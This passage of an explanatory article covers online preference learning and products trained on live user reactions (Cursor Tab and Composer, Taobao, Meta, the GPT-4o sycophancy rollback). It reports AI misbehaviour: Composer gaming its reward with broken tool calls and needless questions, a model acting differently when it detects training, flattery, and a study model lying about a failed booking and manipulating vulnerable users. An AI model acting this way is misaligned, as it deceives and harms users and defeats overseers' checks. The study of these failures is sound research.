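The experiments tested a cruder method than the one in the theorem. The team used a much smaller λ, at most 0.8, and did not store the matrix. They approximated the update from the curvature of the current loss, plus a damping number that grows during training. This number makes later steps smaller, but it applies equally to every feature. In the two-feature example, a single comparison would again change both weights by the same amount, as a plain gradient step does.

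The reward models used features from Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The main dataset was UltraFeedback, about 64,000 prompts with responses that GPT-4 had rated. In one test, each method trained on 6,400 comparisons in batches of eight, either picked at random or selected to be informative:

| Reward model and comparisons | Accuracy, standard fitting | Accuracy, one-pass | Time, standard fitting | Time, one-pass |
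|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random | 69.5% | 69.0% | 4,876 s | 1,456 s |
| Llama, selected | 69.8% | 70.4% | 4,982 s | 1,489 s |
| Qwen, random | 67.4% | 66.8% | 4,653 s | 1,312 s |
| Qwen, selected | 67.3% | 67.1% | 4,701 s | 1,325 s |

With random comparisons, which best isolate the fitting method, the one-pass model was about half a point less accurate on both networks. The reported variation in each figure is about as large, so the methods were nearly tied on accuracy.

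The one-pass model was 3.3 to 3.5 times as fast as the standard method. Going through the whole history once after every batch of eight comparisons would process about 400 times as many comparisons as a single pass, so either the standard method did far less refitting than that, or most of the time went to other work.

With 30,000 random comparisons, the one-pass model learned faster and reached higher accuracy than a standard model trained with basic gradient descent. Its lead shrank when both used Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight. Developers normally use Adam or something similar, so they will probably see the smaller improvement.

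Li and colleagues also simulated a deployed system. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and a separate reward model acted as the rater. The data arrived in 20 chunks, and they updated both the policy and the reward model after each one. One-pass and standard fitting performed similarly, even when they trained every weight of a 1-billion-parameter reward model instead of only its last layer. This result is encouraging for deep networks, but forgetting has little opportunity to appear over only 20 chunks.

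### Changing features, changing raters and the policy

The guarantee no longer holds once the network beneath the last layer starts to learn. Suppose the first feature gradually changes from measuring specificity to measuring length. The matrix still has a 20 in that position, so the model makes only tiny updates to the weight on length, even though it has barely measured length. Li and colleagues list changing features as an open problem. A developer can recalculate the matrix with the new features only if they have kept some of the old comparisons.

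A model updated once per rating also adapts slowly when raters change their minds. In the example, a contrary rating about specificity alone moves the specificity weight by 0.036, but would move it by 0.61 if specificity were as poorly measured as friendliness. If the entry had reached 200, the change would be only 0.004. A full refit adapts slowly too, because the old ratings outnumber the new ones.

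One solution is to give older ratings less influence. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) adapts DPO to reduce each comparison's weight exponentially with age. If the weight falls by 1% per time step, a comparison counts for 37% after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. But this also discounts old ratings that are still correct. If a person starts to prefer longer answers, for example, their old ratings favoring accurate answers probably still apply.

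In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) tried to make a system forget only the preferences that had changed. The system chooses which of several models' responses to show each user, and uses a matrix like M to decide when to explore. If its prediction is further off than usual for that user, it restores uncertainty only about the features of the response it got wrong. They tested it on ratings from 1,500 people, with simulated changes in preference. Under moderate drift, it scored 4 points higher than always showing the predicted favourite, and 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything equally. When preferences were stable, it did about as well as always showing the predicted favourite.

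*PEARL*, however, stores interactions and periodically retrains its small network on recent ones before rebuilding the matrix, so it isn't a one-pass method. It uses the matrix only to choose responses, so the experiment doesn't test whether restoring uncertainty would help Li and colleagues' weight updates.

Preferences may drift only slightly in some products. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how chat models were repeatedly improved in production, reports that preference labels from different periods stayed consistent. Adding a new batch of labels made the reward model more accurate on that batch without much changing its accuracy on earlier ones.

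The theorem also leaves out policy training. It assumes that the system can immediately find and show the highest-scoring response. A language model can show only what it writes, so even if the reward model rated style D correctly, the system couldn't show that style until the policy produced it. The regret bound doesn't count the time the policy needs to learn, or any damage from exploiting a wrong score while learning.

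### Forgetting, and replaying some of the old ratings

Without the matrix, recent ratings can overwrite what a model learned from older ones. In the two-feature example, suppose the true weights are 1 for specificity and −2 for friendliness. Suppose also that every new comparison is between two responses, one of which is one point more specific and one point friendlier than the other. These ratings show only that the two weights should add up to −1. Plain gradient steps lower both weights equally, taking specificity from 1 to 0 and friendliness from 0 to −1. The model now fits the new ratings but gives no weight to specificity, even though the older ratings showed that people like specific answers. With the matrix, the friendliness weight moves twenty times as far as the specificity weight, so specificity ends near 0.90 and friendliness near −1.90.

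Randomly mixed ratings would cause less trouble because each batch would resemble the earlier ones. But as the policy learns, the outputs people rate change. Once the policy stops writing in the overrated style C, new ratings no longer include C, and updating the reward model only on new ratings of other styles could let C's score drift back up.

*RENEW* (2026) describes forgetting in a related case, where a model that predicts what will happen in an environment is trained on preferences. Plain gradient training on batches of 64 labels raised a pretrained model's accuracy from 86.8% to 88.6%, but the model got a few predictions wrong that it had previously got right. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the same training made the pretrained model worse overall. Choosing comparisons on which several models disagreed raised accuracy in the first case to 99.1% and improved the Sokoban model, so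 careful selection may also reduce forgetting.

Forgetting can be mild. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) compares ways to personalise a language model as feedback arrives in five chunks. Incremental updates that reused no past data recovered most of the benefit of retraining from scratch. However, the model had already trained on half of the data before the first chunk, which gave it a good starting point.

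A developer can also help a reward model retain what it learned from older comparisons by replaying a random sample of them alongside the new ones in each update. If each update uses 64 new and 64 old comparisons, the model processes about 400,000 comparisons over 200,000 ratings, compared with 313 million if it were retrained from scratch after every batch. Christiano and colleagues used replay heavily for their Atari reward model, training it repeatedly on the latest 3,000 comparisons.

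Random replay repeats early ratings more often than later ones. Over the 3,125 batches, it would replay a comparison from the first batch about nine times on average, one from the middle 0.7 times, and one from the last batch never. Sampling recent comparisons more often would correct this imbalance and help when raters' judgments change over time, but it would protect less against forgetting what the model learned from the oldest comparisons.

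*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) reports that replay can keep an agent's reward predictor working on old tasks as the agent learns new ones. After the agent had trained on all the tasks, the predictor separated success from failure on an early task about as well as when it had first learned that task (99%, 106% and 101% as well in three runs), but the policy could no longer do the task. A policy can relearn a task from a reward model that still scores it correctly, using more computation but no new human ratings.

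## Products trained on live user reactions at Cursor and OpenAI

The methods above are meant to extract as much information as possible from each rating. A popular product gets more ratings than its developers can easily use, because people rate its output whenever they accept it, ignore it or complain about it. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has trained two models on such reactions and releases updated versions several times a day.

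### Accepted and rejected code suggestions

Cursor Tab predicts the next change a programmer will make and suggests it, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. The model runs whenever someone types or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Asghari and colleagues' fixed-data training used 200,000 choices, and Cursor Tab receives that many requests in 43 seconds.

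Unwanted suggestions distract programmers, so the model should show nothing when there is too little information to predict what someone will do next. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a competing product, used a separate filter for this. A simple formula computed a score from 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor's team wanted the Tab model itself to learn when to show nothing.

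They explain their reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive average reward only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The average reward is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance. For a different threshold t, a developer could set the reward to 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can then suggest changes elsewhere in the code.

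This system has no reward model. The policy makes suggestions at random according to its own probabilities, and each suggestion then changes the weights by

reward × ∇ ln π(suggestion)

where ∇ ln π is again the direction that makes the suggestion more likely. This is the policy gradient method. A theorem guarantees that these changes, averaged over the policy's own suggestions, point in the direction that raises the average reward fastest.

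The guarantee depends on how often each suggestion appears, so it fails if the data come from an older policy. Suppose the model can show suggestion X, which programmers accept 60% of the time, or suggestion Y, which they accept 40% of the time, or nothing. Each option has its own adjustable weight:

| Option | Average reward | Share under old policy | Share under current policy | Update from current data | Update from old data |
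|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.35 | 10% | 60% | +0.06 | −0.03 |
| Y | 0.15 | 50% | 30% | −0.03 | +0.04 |
| Nothing | 0 | 40% | 10% | −0.03 | −0.01 |

The old data contain five times as many Ys as Xs, so Y's smaller rewards outweigh X's larger ones, and the update makes the better suggestion less likely. The two policies in this example differ far more than a model changes in a few hours, and the earlier experiments on delay showed that language models can often learn from somewhat old responses.

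Cursor avoids the problem by giving each new version of the model to users and collecting their reactions. Releasing a version and gathering the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which the product handles 25 to 33 million requests. Even if only one request in a hundred led to a suggestion, each update could draw on at least 250,000 reactions, compared with 64 choices in Asghari and colleagues' incremental training. Cursor's updates are therefore very infrequent relative to the number of ratings, even though they are only hours apart.

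The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, and nearly all the suggestions that disappeared were ones programmers would have rejected. If they had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79, still accept about 30, and reject about 49 instead of 70.

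Jackson and colleagues compared the new model only with the previous one. They did not test a model trained once on many past reactions. Such a model might have learned nearly the same threshold, since Copilot's filter suggests that a fairly simple model can learn something about when not to show a suggestion.

Changes to the editor can also reduce rejections. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a newer Copilot model whose reward comes from a language model that grades each suggestion as acceptable or not. Live users only take part in tests of finished versions. One new version, together with changes to the editor, reduced dismissed suggestions per user by 10%, though the drop was not statistically significant after correcting for testing many measures. In another test, Microsoft kept the model the same but stopped showing people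 suggestions they had already ignored, and dismissals fell by 22%. A drop in rejections is therefore good evidence for a training method only if the rest of the product stays the same.

Learning from acceptances also leaves a gap in the data. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that a system that shows nothing cannot observe whether the user wanted help, and that rewarding visible acceptances favours moments when people accept easily. If the model stops showing a good suggestion, nobody can rate it, as with style D in the worked example.

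Cursor's heavy traffic makes this problem less serious. Suppose a situation comes up once in 100,000 requests, and the model still makes a particular suggestion 1% of the time when it does. With 400 million requests a day, programmers would see that suggestion about 40 times a day, often enough for their reactions to show within days that they like it. In a product with 10,000 requests a day, someone would see it about once every three years.

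### A new version of a coding agent every five hours

Cursor later used the same approach for Composer, a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Developers usually train such agents on simulated tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulating the computer is much easier than simulating the user, and that training on real use avoids errors in the simulated user. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes detect whether its environment is real, and behaves differently in training than in the product.

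Cursor described the process in March 2026. It begins with billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current version of the model. The company turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, and tests the new version on a collection of coding tasks. If performance hasn't declined significantly, the company releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so the data come entirely or almost entirely from the version that Cursor is updating.

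Jackson and colleagues report results from a test of Composer 1.5 that randomly assigned users to different versions:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Users who send a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The improvements are small, and Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The shorter waiting time could explain some of the drop in complaints. As with Tab, it did not publish a comparison with a model retrained from scratch on the same reactions, so the test can't show how much keeping the weights helped or whether the method needed fewer ratings.

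The gains are so small that an individual reaction gives almost no information about whether the latest change helped, which helps explain why the company doesn't update the model after every reaction. Jackson and colleagues say that the reward is noisy and that progress requires large batches. If 80% of edits normally stay in the code, a 2.28% improvement would raise this to 81.8%, and a standard test would need about 7,700 edits from each version to detect the difference reliably. If the improvement came from ten equal updates, detecting the effect of one would take about 770,000 edits from each version.

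Training on real use also produced two exploits. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor discarded training examples with invalid calls, so Composer began to issue broken ones on tasks where it was likely to fail and so avoided the penalty for failing.

The mechanism is probably the one Tang and colleagues' results suggested for fixed-data training. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model succeeds at a certain kind of task 20% of the time. Its attempts then earn −0.6 on average, so training makes them less likely and shifts probability to other outputs. Broken commands never appeared in the training data, so nothing made them less likely. Cursor fixed this by including them as negative examples.

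In the second exploit, Composer asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful, but this flaw kept rewarding the model for asking more of them. The share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward.

The Tab reward has a similar structure, since showing nothing earns 0 and a suggestion likely to fail earns less. This was intentional, because programmers can keep typing without a suggestion. But someone who asks an agent to change a program usually wants the change, so a reward that makes doing nothing the safe option can be a serious mistake.

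Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more ways to exploit its reward, but argue that it also makes exploits harder to hide. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users need to get their work done and will react if it cheats, so each exploit becomes, in their words, a "bug report". They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward must mean a better model.

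But the two exploits arose because the reward did not capture what users wanted. Cursor's staff had to notice the problems, work out the causes and rewrite the rules. A user annoyed by a broken command could not correct Composer the way raters corrected style C in the worked example, because the training discarded that interaction. Updating the model more often would only have reinforced the behavior sooner.

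Live users make some exploits easier to detect. A sudden fall in the number of edits shows up in a product's statistics, and users may complain about it. But a five-hour cycle can produce more than 30 versions a week, so a company has to monitor the right statistics continuously, including overnight, which is when Ziegler and colleagues missed their reversed reward.

Longer tasks may also slow the cycle. Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for several hours before the user returns. The user's judgment of a finished result is more informative than a reaction to a single edit, but Cursor will get fewer ratings, and they may apply to a version it has already replaced.

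Cursor may combine continual updates with occasional restarts. It built Composer 2.5 on the same publicly available model as Composer 2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and credits the improvement to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods. If Cursor trained Composer 2.5 from the original Kimi weights, the model would not include the updates made between major versions, although the collected user reactions could still be useful.

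### Daily updates at Taobao and restarts at Meta

Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, provides a rare test of whether continual updates help a live product. Its home page suggests searches before a shopper types anything. In *AIGQ*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 30 billion parameters to write these suggestions, partly using the predictions of a second model that estimates how likely a shopper is to click. Each day, the second model trains further on the latest clicks, and the language model then trains further against the updated predictions. Both models keep their weights, so this is close to incremental training with a reward model, but with one update a day.

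In a ten-day test with real shoppers, updating the policy daily consistently raised the click rate. Xu and colleagues attribute this to keeping the policy in line with shoppers' current interests. Demand on a shopping site can change quickly with the season or a sale, so even a well-trained policy may become outdated if it stops learning. The click model also ranks the suggestions shoppers see, so some of the improvement may come from a better match between the policy and the ranking system.

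The test compared updating the policy with leaving it unchanged. A policy retrained from its starting weights each day on the newest predictions would also have reflected current demand, but the test did not include one. The result supports using fresh reactions in a changing market, but gives no evidence about whether to reset the weights.

Chatbots are harder to train on live reactions because users rarely rate individual replies. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues used a language model to classify the messages in more than a million ChatGPT conversations. Only 1.25% of user messages expressed praise or satisfaction. Another 26.5% showed what was wrong with the previous reply by repeating or refining a request, for example by asking for more detail.

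Jin and colleagues had a model use these corrections to rewrite the unsatisfactory replies, then trained it with DPO to prefer the rewrites. A developer can learn more from a correction than from a thumbs-down because the correction describes what was wrong. When simulated users pointed out the faulty step in mathematics solutions, the model's average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The method uses stored conversations, so it doesn't require frequent releases.

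Meta used both live reactions and paid raters to train the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 versions of the model, and Meta released eight of them to the public between August 2024 and April 2025. Meta apparently restarted training from Llama 3.1 for each version, using newly collected conversations and ratings, which makes this a commercial example of retraining in rounds.

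Seven of the eight public versions increased engagement in week-long tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how many people used the characters and 19.4% in how much those people used them. These figures can't be compared with Cursor's because the products and measures differ, but they show that a live product can improve steadily with monthly restarts.

The team tried to predict several user reactions, including a thumbs-up and whether the person continued the conversation within ten minutes. The data remained noisy even after extensive filtering, so paid raters' comparisons provided the main reward. The team used only the thumbs-up and continuation predictions, and only to help choose training examples.

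Version 12 showed that over-optimisation can also affect a restarted policy in a live product. On prompts from ordinary users, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers the figure was only 43.7%, and in the live test use per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now aims for about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning.

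### OpenAI's thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with them too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update was an ordinary model release, not incremental training, and its reinforcement learning combined several reward signals.

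OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks that this and other changes, including ones involving memory and newer data, weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had seemed beneficial by itself.

A constructed example shows how a modest change in the balance between two rewards can produce a large change in behaviour. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1 point and a flattering answer 0.4, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.2 and 0.9:

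| Weight on thumbs reward | Honest answer's total | Flattering answer's total | Flattering share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.60 | 17% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.65 | 73% |

The values in the last column hold if the starting model gives the two answers equal probability and the KL weight β is 0.05. Several small changes that each reduced the influence of the main reward could together have the same effect.

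OpenAI did not catch the problem in its tests before release. Results on its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, judging by measures such as thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, and how much they used the product. A model trained partly to get a thumbs-up was likely to do well on those measures.

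The model's behaviour seemed slightly wrong to some expert testers. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive response from users and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and was complete the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce it. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

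In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Someone may like an answer that supports a bad decision, then regret the decision a month later. A rating collected within seconds can't reflect that regret, and a system that updates every few hours has to rely on ratings that arrive quickly.

The mistake therefore differed from overrating style C, which raters disliked. If users approve more of flattering answers, a reward model that predicts this is accurate, and new ratings will confirm its prediction. Training then reinforces flattery more efficiently as the reward model's predictions improve. Preventing this requires a source of judgement other than user ratings, such as the expert testers whom OpenAI overruled.

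OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release. *SAGE* (2026) describes a similar check in another live product, a chatbot. The system improves the chatbot's instructions, without changing its weights, by testing up to three new versions on real users for about 48 hours. The version that brings the most people back the next day replaces the old one, but only if it does no worse on separate tests of safety and sycophancy. New versions also have to pass a clinical review before users see them.

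### Simulated users whom a model can manipulate

Tests like these may miss harmful behaviour that affects only a few users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the simulated users talked with the latest version of the model, and the researchers trained it on those users' ratings with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). KTO needs only a good or bad label for each response, whereas DPO needs a comparison between two responses.

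The team studied four situations. In one, the model tried to book a ticket, but the tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give a bad rating if the model told them about the error. After training, the model claimed the booking had succeeded, pretended nothing had happened, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In the other three, it encouraged harmful habits, left out the risks of a dangerous choice, or agreed with extreme political opinions.

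The starting model had safety training and rarely behaved harmfully, except in some conversations about dangerous choices, but harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. Fresh ratings probably contributed, because a policy that becomes slightly more manipulative produces more manipulative responses for users to reward in the next round. The researchers didn't include a version trained on fixed data, so they couldn't measure how much the rounds mattered. They blame the faulty ratings more than the training method.

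The team also ran the therapy conversations with only some users open to manipulation. The model could identify these users from descriptions of their character and earlier interactions. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Average results hide this kind of targeting. If manipulation raised approval among these users from 20% to 90%, approval across all users would rise by 1.4 percentage points, which would look like a small success in a product test. Someone reading 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed no difference between this model and the starting model.

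Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the behaviour. Mixing in examples from safety training did little to reduce harm in the therapy conversations, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, however, this filtering led the trained model to discourage users from booking instead of falsely claiming success, and the second model was worse at recognising this.

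The results depend on simulated users, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the situations are unrealistic. Instructions to the simulators determined which users would reward harmful answers, so the experiment can't show how common such users are. Each conversation also had only one or two replies from the model.

A model can also exploit paid raters' mistakes, but Williams and colleagues point out that it usually has no information about the particular person who will rate its answer, so it can only learn behaviour that works on raters in general. In a live product, the user is also the rater, and the conversation may reveal what that user wants to hear.
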